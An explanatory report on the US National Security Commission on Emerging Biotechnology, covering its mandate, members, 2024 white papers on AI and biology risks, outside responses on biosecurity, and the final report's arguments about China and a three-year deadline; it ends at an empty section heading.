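# The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology and its treatment of artificial intelligence

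## What the commission is and what Congress asked it to do

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) is a temporary, bipartisan advisory body in the US legislative branch. Congress created it in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022, the annual law that sets military policy. The commission uses "emerging biotechnology" to mean the design and engineering of biological systems, devices and parts. Examples include crops that need less water and enzymes that pull rare metals out of mining waste. The commission published its final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, in April 2025, with 49 recommendations to Congress.

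AI is prominent in that report. The commissioners argue that AI is helping to turn biology from a field of discovery into a field of design, that China may soon lead the field, and that the United States should spend at least $15 billion over five years to stay ahead. They also accept that an adversary could use the same advances to engineer a pathogen. It is hard to predict how these two claims will affect policy, because a government in a hurry to beat a rival may guard more carefully against a man-made pandemic or may decide that the precautions would take too long.

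### The basic terms

A chatbot learns mainly from text by predicting which words come next, so its information about viruses comes from papers, textbooks and web pages. A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data such as DNA or protein sequences. Some of these models work much as a chatbot does. DNA can be written with four letters, one for each chemical base, and a protein with about twenty, one for each kind of amino acid, so a model can be trained to predict hidden letters in a sequence. In the process, it learns which sequences tend to work in living things. It can then estimate what a mutation will do or propose a sequence that no organism has.

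Other biological models are narrower. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino-acid sequence. Drug designers need to know this shape because most medicines work by attaching to a protein. According to NSCEB, predicting it had been a grand challenge for more than fifty years before AlphaFold's release in 2021. The model depended on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that researchers had mostly worked out one at a time.

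Chatbots and biological AI models also pose different dangers. A chatbot might help a person with little training by explaining a laboratory method or working out why it failed. A biological AI model is much less useful to a beginner, who would not know what to do with its output, but it might let an expert design something more dangerous than anything found in nature. The two risks overlap, because a general model can write and run the code that operates a biological one. Policy analysts still tend to treat them separately. For example, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study of biological threats, treats general-purpose AI models, biological AI tools and DNA synthesis as separate problems of prevention.

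Gene synthesis turns a digital design into physical DNA. A machine builds the DNA chemically, so the maker needs no sample of the organism that the sequence came from. A laboratory can send its file to a company and get the DNA by post, or buy its own synthesizer, which NSCEB says costs tens of thousands of dollars. In gene synthesis screening, the DNA maker checks what sequence the customer has ordered and who the customer is. Much of the appeal of screening is that it works at the same point no matter which AI tool, if any, produced the design.

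Biosafety, biosecurity and biodefense are different jobs. In a laboratory that stores a dangerous virus, biosafety measures such as air filters, protective suits and training keep the staff from accidentally infecting themselves or the town. Biosecurity measures such as locks, background checks and synthesis screening keep the virus, and the knowledge and tools for making it, away from people who would steal it or release it on purpose. Biodefense covers detecting, withstanding and responding to any attack or outbreak that still occurs. The commission left most of biodefense to other bodies and kept to the parts that new biotechnology changes.

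### Section 1091

Congress established the commission in section 1091 of Public Law 117-81. The text is on the commission's website as U.S. Congress' *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023). Subsection (e) states a narrow purpose, which is to make recommendations on emerging biotechnology as it bears on the "current and future missions and activities of the Department of Defense." Subsection (f), on scope and duties, is much broader. It requires the commission to review advances in "emerging biotechnology and associated technologies" and to consider the methods, means and investments the country needs to "advance and secure" their development.

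The terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" do not appear in the section. The commission could consider AI under the phrase "associated technologies," which appears in five of the twelve matters it must consider. Two other duties cover subjects close to AI: one on the workforce, which mentions data science and bioinformatics (the use of computing to analyze biological data), and one on sharing data among government, industry and universities. Congress therefore allowed the commission to study AI and biology but did not require it to, and left the commissioners to decide how much of their work to give to AI.

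The section does not mention China either. It refers to "global competitiveness", foreign investment and keeping a technological advantage, and it covers international cooperation alongside competition. The commissioners again made their own choice in measuring American progress against China, though it was an unsurprising one in Washington. Soon after the final report came out, the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which briefs lawmakers, suggested in *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) that Congress could also consider competitiveness in a context broader than the Defense Department and China.

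Of the twelve matters, listed (A) to (L), the first six are about gaining and keeping a lead: competitiveness, technological advantage, foreign investment, research, commercial and military development, and talent. Risk first appears in (G), which covers the "risks and threats" that come with advances in "military employment of biotechnology". Item (H) covers ethical, legal, social and environmental considerations, but only for future uses in national security and defense. Item (I) covers ways to set international standards for the tools of biotechnology, for related cybersecurity and for "digital biosecurity". The law does not define that last term, which usually means protecting genetic data and design software from theft or misuse. Item (J), on data sharing, requires privacy and security as well as collaboration. Item (K) calls for "appropriate mechanisms for managing such technology",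 and (L) covers anything else the commission considers relevant to national security.

Congress asked about harm as well as advantage, but it asked narrowly. A state that engineered a pathogen as a weapon would clearly fall under (G), but a leak from a civilian laboratory would not, nor, on a plain reading, would a private group that used an AI tool to design a virus. The commission could address those cases only under its duties on standards and on managing technology, or under the catch-all. The section does not mention accidents, misuse or pandemics. Even the word "secure" is ambiguous, since it could mean keeping a technology from a rival or making it safe.

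The law does not rank the duties, however, so the commission was free to treat catastrophic biological risk as central. At least one outside reader expected it to consider such risks. The law firm Sidley, in *The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023), listed technologies that might count as dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research whose results could be used to cause serious harm, among the topics that could draw more attention.

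### The commissioners and the earlier AI commission

Section 1091 provides for twelve commissioners. The chair and the senior minority member of the Senate and House Armed Services Committees each appoint two, one member of Congress and one person from outside it. The Speaker of the House, the Senate majority leader and the two minority leaders appoint one each. Anyone who did not make an appointment within 45 days of the commission's establishment lost the right to make it. The members from outside Congress must be recognized experts with experience in biotechnology, in its use by policymakers and military leaders, or in national security policy. The law does not reserve a seat for a specialist in AI, public health or biosafety.

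The law provides for 12 commissioners. The final report lists 11, though CRS gave the number as 12 in the same month. The chair is Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. The vice chair, Michelle Rozo, is not a member of Congress. The other legislators are Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, and Representative Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican.

At least four of the seven outsiders came from defense or intelligence, according to short biographies of the members published by ExecutiveGov (2023), a trade news site. Paul Arcangeli had run the staff of the House Armed Services Committee, Dawn Meyerriecks had been a deputy director of the CIA for science and technology, and Dov Zakheim had been the Pentagon's chief financial officer. Alexander Titus had been the Pentagon's assistant director for biotechnology, and his doctorate in machine learning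 and bioinformatics makes him the commissioner whose training most clearly combines AI and biology. Angela Belcher headed the biological engineering department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Eric Schmidt had been chief executive of Google.

Schmidt had previously chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a 15-member body that worked from 2018 until it dissolved on October 1, 2021, less than three months before section 1091 became law. Congress had told that commission to consider how to advance AI, machine learning and "associated technologies" so as to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States." Section 1091 uses the same formula, with biotechnology and biomanufacturing in place of AI and machine learning. The phrase "associated technologies" had allowed the AI commission to consider biology, and it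 also allowed the biotechnology commission to consider AI.

The AI commission's final report, published in March 2021, counted biotechnology among the technologies associated with AI and predicted that combining the two would help with health and food production. It also warned Congress that AI might enable someone to engineer a pathogen to be lethal or to target people with a particular genetic profile. Nine months later, Congress passed the biotechnology commission's mandate, which mentions neither AI nor pathogens.

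### How the commission worked

Research for the final report ran from April 2023 to February 2025. NSCEB says it met or interviewed more than 1,800 people from over 30 countries and drew on classified as well as public material. Its members and staff also visited laboratories, factories, farms and military bases. The commissioners defined national security broadly to include economic resilience, health, food and energy as well as defense. This definition goes well beyond the Defense Department missions in the purpose clause, although the broader wording of subsection (f) partly supports it.

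All the commissioners reviewed and approved the text. This carries political weight for a document on industrial policy and China, because two Republicans and two Democrats in Congress support the same 49 recommendations. But a text that every member must accept tends to omit whatever the members could not settle, and there is no dissent to show what was left out. The number of people consulted is evidence of breadth, but it doesn't show how the commissioners weighed a biosafety officer's worries against a company founder's.

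The commission also issued a classified annex, as Section 1091 allows, on how policymakers should prioritize biotechnology for national security. It is open only to readers with a security clearance and a demonstrated need to know, so outsiders cannot judge how much it would strengthen or weaken the public argument.

### Powers and end date

The commission is legally a "legislative advisory committee". It can hire staff, borrow officials from other agencies and request information from any federal department, which must supply it. Section 1091 does not authorize it to write rules, fund laboratories or compel companies to hand over records. Its recommendations take effect only if Congress or the executive branch acts on them.

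The commission lacks formal power, but its members include four sitting legislators who can put its proposals into bills. It also has a period after the final report to promote those proposals, which NSCEB planned to spend helping members of Congress and the administration get the recommended legislation introduced and passed. The length of that period therefore matters, and the original timetable changed.

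| Step | Section 1091 as Congress first passed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | Within one year of establishment (January 2023) | December 2023 |
| Final report | Within two years of establishment (January 2024) | April 8, 2025 |
| End of the commission | 18 months after the final report | December 31, 2026 |

Research for the final report began only in April 2023, when the interim report was already overdue. NSCEB's *Interim Report* (2023) came out that December. Congress relaxed the schedule at least once. The original law gave the commission two years to produce the final report, but the *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act* (2024), a bill Khanna introduced in October 2024, amends a deadline of "3 years". The bill proposed adding six months to that deadline and replacing the 18-month rule with a fixed closing date of December 31, 2026.

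His bill never became law, but its closing date did. NSCEB (2026) wrote in its September newsletter that its "statutory authority from Congress expires on December 31, 2026". Another act of Congress must have set that date, but it is less clear when. NSCEB (2024) announced in July of that year that its work would continue through 2026, and the final report's publication in April 2025 fits Khanna's longer deadline better than the three-year one, which both suggest an early change. But the final report still describes the commission's remaining life as 18 months from publication, "as required by statute", which suggests a later one.

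Under the 18-month rule, the commission would have closed on October 8, 2026, twelve weeks earlier than it now will. A week after that date, it announced a paper on using biotechnology to secure the country's fertilizer supply, as the lawyer Lynn Bergeson (2026) reported in *NSCEB Publishes Paper on How Biotechnology Can Secure America's Fertilizer Supply*. The September newsletter, published under the name of the executive director, Caitlin Frazer, had asked supporters to think of one new action they would take in 2027, when the commission will no longer exist to press for its outstanding recommendations.

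## The commission's 2024 papers on AI and biology

The commission set out its early thinking on AI in its interim report of December 2023. Its three aims at the time were to prepare the government for the "age of biology", to accelerate innovation, and to "protect against misuse and promote norms for responsible use". The report makes few firm proposals apart from some farm legislation and a few letters to officials. It mostly lists what the commissioners planned to study next, so its most informative feature is where it places each subject.

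The commissioners put AI under innovation. They wrote that other government bodies had already studied its promise and risks in depth, and that the commission's own interest was in helping experts use it to "responsibly accelerate" biotechnology. They planned to look at how biologists could get easier access to AI tools and how to improve the quality and quantity of biological data. They also planned to look at what safeguards might be needed, which they discussed in only one sentence.

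The chapter on misuse is less than three pages long and does not name AI, although it mentions the risks of combining biology with "other emerging technologies". In its most concrete passage, the commissioners noted that nobody had codified best practices for screening DNA orders or for building safeguards into synthesizers, and they planned to assess ways of doing so. They also expected new technology to help with defense, for example by detecting an outbreak early from traces in wastewater.

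Jason Kelly chaired the commission at the time. NSCEB announced Todd Young as the new chair in September 2024. Kelly left before the final report, so it lists 11 commissioners instead of 12.

### Chatbots, biological models and misuse

In January 2024, the commission's staff addressed AI directly in four white papers of about two pages each. The commissioners advised on the papers but did not formally adopt them. The first three carry a note that they do not necessarily represent the commission's official positions. The note on the fourth describes its contents as ideas the commission was considering as it developed official recommendations.

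NSCEB's *Introduction to AI and Biotech* (2024) separates chatbots from biological AI models, which the staff called "biological design tools". The staff wrote that anyone can use a chatbot, but using a biological model requires an understanding of both biology and computer science. The rest of the series depends on this distinction because the staff judged the danger by who was using which tool.

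The staff named three risks in this first paper. The first is that the United States will fail to take advantage of AI in biotechnology and cede ground to its competitors. The second is inaccurate models, which could waste researchers' time and money, and the third is that AI could help someone create and spread a harmful biological agent. The order may not be a ranking, but it is odd to count slow adoption as a risk of AI, and doing so lists a lost commercial lead alongside an engineered pathogen.

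The staff were also surer of the benefits than of the danger. They wrote that the field was "on the verge of a breakthrough moment" like the arrival of ChatGPT, without explaining how they judged the timing. But they said there was "very little quantitative study" of whether AI tools could help anyone make or use a harmful biological agent.

NSCEB's *Emerging Technologies* (2024), the second paper, gives eleven examples of AI used in biology and does not say how any of them could be misused. Robots at the company Emerald Cloud Labs make and test proteins and DNA with little human help. Salesforce's ProGen model generates proteins that do not exist in nature. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and the University of Oxford built a tool that predicts future variants of viruses such as HIV and influenza, which could help vaccine makers prepare. The same predictions might interest someone who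 wanted to make a virus more dangerous. Leaving out misuse is understandable in a paper about benefits, since the staff covered it in the next one.

That third paper, NSCEB's *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), sorts the risks by the type of tool, the user's skill and the user's intent. The staff saw serious danger in an expert using a biological AI model, because the expert could design a pathogen that was more harmful or that escaped screening or detection. There was also a small chance that the expert would design something harmful by accident. Amateurs were unlikely to be able to use a biological model. The only risk the staff listed for an amateur using a chatbot was overconfidence, since the amateur might wrongly believe they knew everything needed to build a weapon. They listed no risk of current concern for an expert using a chatbot.

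The staff wrote that chatbots at the time "do not significantly increase the risk" that someone will create a bioweapon. They cited a magazine article and a RAND report, and argued that a chatbot might quickly find a mutation that makes a virus spread faster, but that the mutation is already in published papers. They added that putting it into a virus takes extensive hands-on training, which a chatbot cannot provide.

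Both steps are weaker than they look. Published information can still be hard for a beginner to find, judge and apply, and a chatbot helps with all three. A chatbot can't do lab work, but it can suggest why an experiment failed. The staff recognized this in their own table, which lists tips for troubleshooting experiments and ideas for developing or dispersing new pathogens among the "advantages" of a chatbot for an expert. They still wrote that an expert's use of a chatbot posed no risk of concern.

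The staff admitted that the evidence was thin. Most of what they knew came from proofs of concept, and few studies had tried to measure the actual risk from either kind of tool. For example, researchers had used biological AI models to generate potentially risky sequences on a computer, but nobody had shown that those sequences would produce a harmful agent. The thin evidence is as good a reason to be uncertain about chatbots as about biological models, but the staff were uncertain only about biological models.

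The staff also expected the distinction between chatbots and biological models to blur. A chatbot that could operate a biological model would give amateurs access to tools that the staff thought only experts could use. They called this prospect "still far from a reality" but reported that one company had already announced a chatbot, available only to its employees, that controlled a suite of biological models.

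The judgment about chatbots was soon out of date. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a science policy group, held a meeting on AI and biology that officials from the commission attended. Several participants stressed that general-purpose AI could make biological knowledge and problem-solving accessible to more people, including malicious ones. Others, like the commission's staff in 2024, were more worried about sophisticated users of biological models.

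Evidence about the biological models has been slower to arrive. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) still found "a distinct lack of empirical data" on the models' biosecurity risks. The staff's fear about screening has gained some official support, however. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, has warned that AI might design dangerous DNA sequences that current screening tools could not detect.

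### Eleven options for Congress and the president

The fourth paper, NSCEB's *Policy Options for AIxBio*, came out on January 31, 2024. The staff offered eleven options and cited an existing law, bill or order as a model for some of them. A cloud laboratory, in the fourth row below, is an automated laboratory that researchers can use remotely.

| Option | Who would act | Model cited |
|---|---|---|
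| Set up a central office to collect and standardize biological data | Congress or the president | None |
| Dedicate a high-performance computing cluster to AI and biology | Congress, through an agency such as the Energy Department | None |
| Pilot a national AI research resource for biotechnology | National Science Foundation | October 2023 executive order on AI, section 5.2(a)(i) |
| Build a national network of cloud laboratories | National Science Foundation, Energy Department | None |
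| Form a consortium of government, industry and universities | An agency such as NIST | Public Law 118-31, section 223; National Quantum Initiative Act, section 201 |
| Form an international working group | Congress, through a body such as the Five Eyes intelligence alliance | Five AIs Act (H.R. 6425) |
| Set up a "sandbox" to try out national security uses | Defense Department, with industry | Quantum sandbox bill (H.R. 2739) |
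| Write guidance on publishing the code of potentially harmful models | Defense and Energy Departments, National Science Foundation, National Institutes of Health | None |
| Create an independent group to assess the risks of AI models | Congress would authorize NIST, which would consult the intelligence agencies | None |
| Assess future risks and countermeasures every year | Intelligence agencies | None |
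| Compare US progress with that of adversaries | A new executive branch office | S. 1873 |

The staff placed the first seven options under promoting innovation, the next two under oversight of AI models, and the last two under future risk. The last group includes the comparison with adversaries, so the staff again treated falling behind as a risk. Only three options, the two on oversight and the other one on future risk, are mainly about preventing harm. The staff cited no law or bill as a model for any of these three, so Congress or the agencies would have had to design them from scratch.

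The harm-prevention options are also vague about what they would require. The independent group at NIST would test models for biological risks and adapt its methods as the models changed. But the staff did not say whether developers would have to submit their models, or what would happen to a model that did badly. They did say that the group should work quickly enough that its assessments would not "stifle innovation".

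In the paper, the staff explained that they wanted to compare the United States with its adversaries so that the government could "appropriately calibrate AIxBio oversight policies to prevent ceding any competitive advantage." The government would then decide how strictly to oversee a dangerous technology based partly on how well a rival is doing. This makes some sense if strict rules at home merely move the work to China, but less sense for a pandemic, which would harm Americans wherever it began and however far ahead their companies were.

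### The executive order on AI

The staff drew on President Biden's October 2023 executive order for only one option, the research resource for biotechnology. The order had launched a general pilot program, and the staff proposed a version with data, models and infrastructure specific to biology. They could also have drawn on the order's provisions on gene synthesis screening for federally funded life sciences research, but the fourth paper does not mention screening.

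President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, and three days later signed Executive Order 14179 on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. NSCEB's final report, published eleven weeks after the revocation, still listed the Biden order in a chart of existing biosafety and biosecurity policies.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), which works on epidemics and biological threats, urged the new administration to keep the federal screening framework. In May 2025, the White House ordered its science office to revise the framework within 90 days. The news site Legis1 (2026) reported that, as of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether the office had done so.

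### The joint reply of April 2024

Four organizations sent the commission a joint reply on April 9, 2024: the Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins center, the biological program of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and the Scowcroft Institute of International Affairs at Texas A&M University. *Response to the NSCEB’s Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) praised all three aims of the interim report, especially the one on misuse. The organizations welcomed the commissioners' plan to work on DNA screening and commended the staff for including each of the eleven options.

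Hopkins and colleagues mainly objected that the commission had not said which dangers mattered most. They asked it to give priority to two kinds of AI capability. The first would make it faster or easier to bring back viruses with pandemic potential that are extinct or survive only in laboratories and collections. The second would help someone create a new or enhanced agent that could start a pandemic. They did not estimate how likely either event was, so their case rests mostly on how bad it would be. In response to the worry about stifling innovation, they argued that rules aimed at such a narrow set of dangers would leave the vast majority of work on AI and biology alone.

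Hopkins and colleagues also thought the commission's safeguards would act too late. Wastewater surveillance can detect an outbreak only after it has started, and DNA screening can stop a dangerous design only when someone tries to have it made. They wanted developers to test highly capable models before releasing them and to deal with any pandemic-level danger they found, for example by limiting the training data.

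They disagreed directly with the staff about whether competition or protecting the public should come first. They accepted that the government should know where the country stood, but wrote that oversight "should not be primarily calibrated" to competitive analyses and that its main purpose should be to protect the public from the worst consequences of the technology. They added that a good policy would also leave room for a strong biotechnology industry.

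Several of their other requests would have made the staff's options stricter. They asked the commission to spell out the independent risk group's duties before anyone created it. These would include identifying the most serious risks, defining which models to cover and setting up ways to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming public. Most tools could get a quick assessment, but those that made it cheaper, faster or easier to build a pandemic pathogen would need a rigorous one. The group would need enough staff and money to do both.

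The paper by Hopkins and colleagues doubted that guidance on publishing code would achieve much. By the time a scientist submits a paper, collaborators have already shared any dangerous information in it, often with no security. Journals have also repeatedly told the government that they do not want to make these decisions. Hopkins and colleagues asked for federal review before anyone funded or began the work, and for a way to block open release if a dangerous project got past that review.

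The authors supported the cloud laboratories but attached the most conditions to them. These laboratories reduce the skill needed to run an experiment, and companies were already building assistants that would let a user program an experiment in ordinary language. Customers ship in their own biological samples, and the laboratory has few ways to check what is in them. The authors wanted rules for verifying samples, checking customers' identities and logging every user and experiment, in place before the network opened or at least at the same time. The commission also sponsored a workshop that year at which participants considered the potential for misuse. The workshop is recorded in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology* (2024).

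Automated laboratories could also produce large new datasets for training AI. Hopkins and colleagues asked for controlled access to data that raise pandemic risk, such as data on how well a virus spreads or evades immunity. They wanted similar conditions on the computing cluster and the research resource, with checks on the projects, people, settings, data and outputs involved.

The remaining options needed less work. The paper strongly supported the consortium, provided that members shared what they learned about serious biological risks and that the consortium managed participating companies' conflicts of interest. It favored extending international work beyond the Five Eyes countries and producing common standards. It backed the yearly intelligence assessments but noted that assessments alone do not reduce risk. It also supported the sandbox, which it said could also teach policymakers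 how to regulate the technology.

Hopkins and colleagues then made four requests that had no counterpart among the eleven options:

- Congress should require developers of models with significant potential for misuse to evaluate and "red team" them, which means deliberately trying to draw out dangerous behavior. A federal agency should audit the models and tell Congress what new powers it would need to act on the results.
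- Every maker of synthetic DNA and of synthesis machines should have to screen its customers and orders, and every buyer should have to use a company that does so.
- The commission should assess ways to manage access to the most dangerous biological AI models. Many developers of these models are academics who release the trained model for anyone to download, whereas a chatbot company can keep its model on its own computers and control who uses it.
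- The government should invest in people who understand both AI and biology, especially those able to red team AI models. The authors suggested new degree programs, more money for NIST and more green cards for scientists with doctorates.

The largest gap in the staff's plan was in its request for mandatory testing. In April 2024, it was unclear whether any federal agency had the authority to audit a model, or what the government could do if it found a dangerous one. The problem remained twenty months later, when Pannu (2025) testified to Congress and asked lawmakers to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, define the narrow set of biological models that pose risks to society.

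### What reached the final report

The commission published more papers on the subject later in 2024. In July, NSCEB's *Leveraging Biological Data* (2024) called for better infrastructure and common standards so that researchers could combine data from different sources. It also warned that misuse of the data could threaten privacy and national security. In another paper, on gene synthesis, NSCEB concluded that existing voluntary guidance might be inadequate to prevent harm. The commission was therefore moving toward the joint reply's position on screening well before the final report.

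By April 2025, the proposals aimed at AI models had fared worse than those on data and laboratories and the comparison with rivals. The commissioners dropped the guidance on publishing code and folded the risk-assessment group into a proposed federal office with a much wider job in biosafety and biosecurity. They did not adopt mandatory testing of AI models or limits on access to the most dangerous ones.

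In the table below, "changed" includes ideas that remain only as part of a broader recommendation. "Dropped" means that none of the 49 recommendations includes the measure, though the commissioners had not necessarily turned against it. According to NSCEB's *2024 End of Year Update* (2024), several of the commission's policy ideas had already become law.

| Option or request | Outcome in the final report | Recommendation |
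|---|---|---|
| Central office for biological data | Changed | 4.1a, 4.1b |
| Dedicated computing cluster | Changed | 4.1a |
| AI research resource for biotechnology | Changed | 4.1a |
| Network of cloud laboratories | Kept | 4.1d |
| Consortium on AI and biology | Changed | 1.1a |
| International working group | Changed | 6.2a |
| Defense Department sandbox | Dropped | None |
| Guidance on publishing harmful code | Dropped | None |
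| Independent risk-assessment group | Changed | 4.4a |
| Yearly intelligence assessment | Changed | 3.3d |
| Comparison with adversaries | Kept | 1.3a |
| Joint reply: priority for two kinds of pandemic risk | Dropped | None |
| Joint reply: mandatory testing and red teaming | Dropped | None |
| Joint reply: mandatory gene synthesis screening | Changed | 4.4a |
| Joint reply: managed access to dangerous biological AI models | Dropped | None |
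| Joint reply: education and training in AI and biology | Changed | 5.2b |
| Joint reply: more green cards for scientists | Kept | 5.3a |

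## How the final report presents AI, China and biological danger

The commissioners justify spending at least $15 billion on biotechnology by arguing that AI is turning biology into something people can design, that a sudden breakthrough is coming, that whichever country reaches it first will keep its lead, and that China is close. They conclude that Congress must act within three years, by speeding up biotechnology at home and slowing it down in China. They have good evidence that AI has changed biology and that China has advanced quickly. They have much less evidence that a country can never regain a lost lead, although the final report's urgency depends on that claim.

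### From discovery to design

NSCEB compares biology today with chemistry in the 1880s, when chemical engineers learned to make synthetic materials such as plastic, and with physics in the 1940s, when theory led to the atomic bomb and the computer. Biology has been slower to become a field of engineering because living things are so complicated. Humans have about 20,000 genes, most of the proteins they code for have several functions, and the same DNA has different effects in hundreds of cell types. AI offers a way around this problem because a model can learn patterns from data even if nobody understands the mechanism behind them. The commissioners expect scientists to eventually "program cells as we program computers".

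The commissioners' main evidence is AlphaFold, and it is strong. A single protein could in theory fold in about 10^300 ways, and listing them all would take longer than the age of the universe. AlphaFold predicts most structures to within the width of an atom, and scientists have used such tools to predict hundreds of millions of structures. Work that once took months or years can now take a weekend. Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who used computers to design proteins with new functions. Baker's work is closer to the commissioners' point, because AlphaFold predicts the shape of a given protein, not which protein to make.

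The evidence is thinner for anything more complicated than a protein. The commissioners mention what Insilico Medicine announced as the first fully AI-generated drug, a treatment for a deadly lung disease. According to the company page they cite, the drug went from the start of the project to its first human trial in 30 months. That is quick, but a first trial mainly tests safety, and most drugs need years of further trials. A diagram in the final report nevertheless shows innovation speeding up from "years to decades" to "days to months".

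The largest item in the commissioners' budget, $5 billion of the $15.1 billion total, would pay for research to make biology "predictably engineerable". They say that biotechnology has not yet matured like electrical or mechanical engineering, where building a finished product is routine. The claim that AI has made biology designable is therefore partly a forecast.

### The "ChatGPT moment"

"There will be a ChatGPT moment for biotechnology," the commissioners write, and they warn that the United States "will never catch up" if China reaches it sooner. They do not define this moment or say when it will come. It could be a model that designs working organisms, a product that millions of people suddenly use, or a rush of investment, and each would call for a different policy. One commissioner, Dov Zakheim, wrote in The Hill opinion piece *America can’t afford to fall behind China in the race*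 that he expected the combination of biotechnology and AI to transform defense, agriculture, health and other fields in less than a decade.

The forecasts in the executive summary are more gradual. NSCEB estimates that most people in the world will have used a product of emerging biotechnology by 2030, and that biomanufacturing (using living cells to make goods) will bring the production of critical chemicals back to the United States by 2035. It expects highly accurate health sensors in the 2040s and mining on the moon and Mars in the 2050s. If the technology arrives over 25 years, a country that started late would have plenty of time to catch up.

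ChatGPT is also an awkward precedent for a lasting lead. Its release in late 2022 surprised the industry, but competitors, including Baidu in China, had their own chatbots within months. If biotechnology has a similar moment, other countries may catch up quite soon with the one that gets there first.

### Whether a country can regain a lost lead

In both of the commissioners' main historical examples, the United States recovered a lead it had lost. Americans were the first to fly, but the country had fallen behind in military aviation by the First World War. It then made airpower a priority in time to benefit enormously in the Second. Americans also invented chips, but the country later lost nearly all of its ability to make the most advanced ones. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022 to subsidize production, and the commissioners write that the United States has "again become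 a global hub for advanced chip manufacturing." Their source is a White House fact sheet celebrating the law's second anniversary, so the recovery may be less complete than they suggest. But if they believe the country has recovered, they can't also believe that a country never recovers from losing a strategic technology.

China's own rise is another counterexample to the idea that early leads are permanent. It came after American scientists had founded the modern biotechnology industry in the 1970s and dominated it for decades.

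The commissioners reply that AI has sped everything up. They write that earlier generations might have had decades to maintain a lead, but "now, the window to act is just years." A country with more biological data could train better models, use them to plan better experiments and collect still more data. Factories and skilled workers also take a long time to replace. American companies estimate that they would need at least eight years to find alternatives to WuXi AppTec, a large Chinese contractor that makes ingredients for many of their medicines.

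Some outside experts see the race in similar terms. Drew Endy, a senior fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, warned in an October 2025 report of a "winner-take-all" race in biotechnology, according to The Washington Times (2025). The commissioners thank Endy in their acknowledgments.

These are good reasons to expect an early lead to last for a while, but eight years is not permanent. If AI allows decades of progress in a few years, it should speed up the country that is behind as well as the leader. The commissioners give no example of a country that lost its lead in a major technology and could never recover it.

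The final report's case for spending early does not depend on such a strong claim. Elsewhere, the report says that spending now would let the country "avoid needing to make a CHIPS Act–sized investment to catch up". This assumes catching up is possible but expensive, which is a good reason to spend early. It is a weaker reason to skip precautions, because a country that can recover from a delay can take some time over safety.

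### How close China is

The chair and vice chair wrote that "a little over a year ago" the commission thought the United States was ahead, but that it now believed the country was falling behind in key areas. The chapter on government organization still says that the country "enjoys the global lead in biotechnology". FDD's *U.S. at Risk of Falling Behind China in Biotechnology* (2025) reads the evidence as showing near-parity in a range of technical and academic fields, which is probably a fairer summary than either of the commission's statements.

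The commissioners took some of their main figures from two think tanks, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). The rest came from a State Department advisory board, the trade news site Labiotech, the trade group BIO and the website of BioMap, a Chinese company that applies AI to biology.

| Measure | Figure in the final report | Source cited |
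|---|---|---|
| US share of the most-cited synthetic biology papers | 45% in 2010, 7% in 2023 | ASPI |
| Chinese share of the same papers | 13% in 2010, 60% in 2023 | ASPI |
| Size of BioMap's AI model | More than 100 billion parameters | BioMap |
| Share of clinical trials started by companies based in China | 3% in 2013, 28% in 2023 | ITIF |
| Market value of Chinese biotechnology firms | Up 100-fold from 2016 to 2021, to $300 billion | State Department advisory board |
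| Chinese spending on biopharmaceutical research | Up 400-fold in a decade | Labiotech |
| US biopharmaceutical companies that depend on Chinese contractors | 79% in 2024 | BIO |

The most striking figures, on synthetic biology papers, come from a tracker in which ASPI compares countries by their share of high-impact research. Citations measure how much attention other researchers pay to a paper, not whether anyone can turn it into a medicine or a material. Synthetic biology is also only one branch of biotechnology, although the heading of the accompanying chart refers to biotechnology research in general. The chart's credit line names an article about trade in medicines, apparently by mistake. The shift in the figures is still far too large for these weaknesses to explain.

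The BioMap figure is much less informative. Parameters are the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, so the figure measures the model's size, not how well it works. AlphaFold has far fewer. NSCEB attributes the claim that the model is the largest of its kind to the company, but reports no test of it against American models. The final report also notes that BioMap, which Baidu's chief executive founded, has an office in Palo Alto and several in China.

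The commissioners overstate the survey of American companies. According to BIO, 79 percent depend on WuXi AppTec and other contractors based in China for at least some of their manufacturing, but the commissioners conclude that the American industry is "utterly reliant" on WuXi AppTec alone. They also use the number to argue for separating the two countries' industries. In the trade press article they cite, BIO used it to argue for caution, warning lawmakers that a sudden break with Chinese contractors could harm millions of patients.

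Nearly all the figures in the table stop in 2023 or earlier, so none of them explains why the commissioners changed their minds between early 2024 and April 2025, though the classified material might. The commissioners also list large American advantages, including capital markets four times the size of China's and more biotechnology patents, companies and Nobel laureates than any other country.

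### The three-year deadline

The commissioners write that the United States must take "swift action in the next three years" or risk a setback from which it may never recover. CSIS's *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report* repeats the warning in the same terms. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025), a trade press account, goes further, saying that the United States will lose its preeminence within three years unless the government acts urgently, which makes the three years a prediction of when the loss will happen instead of a deadline for starting to act.

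The executive summary does not explain why the number is three years. The figure does not follow from the predictions for 2030 to the 2050s, or from the figures on China, which describe past growth and do not project a date. It may be a political judgment, since three years is short enough to hurry Congress but long enough to pass laws. If so, it should carry little weight in deciding how long a safety review can take.

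### Critics of the race

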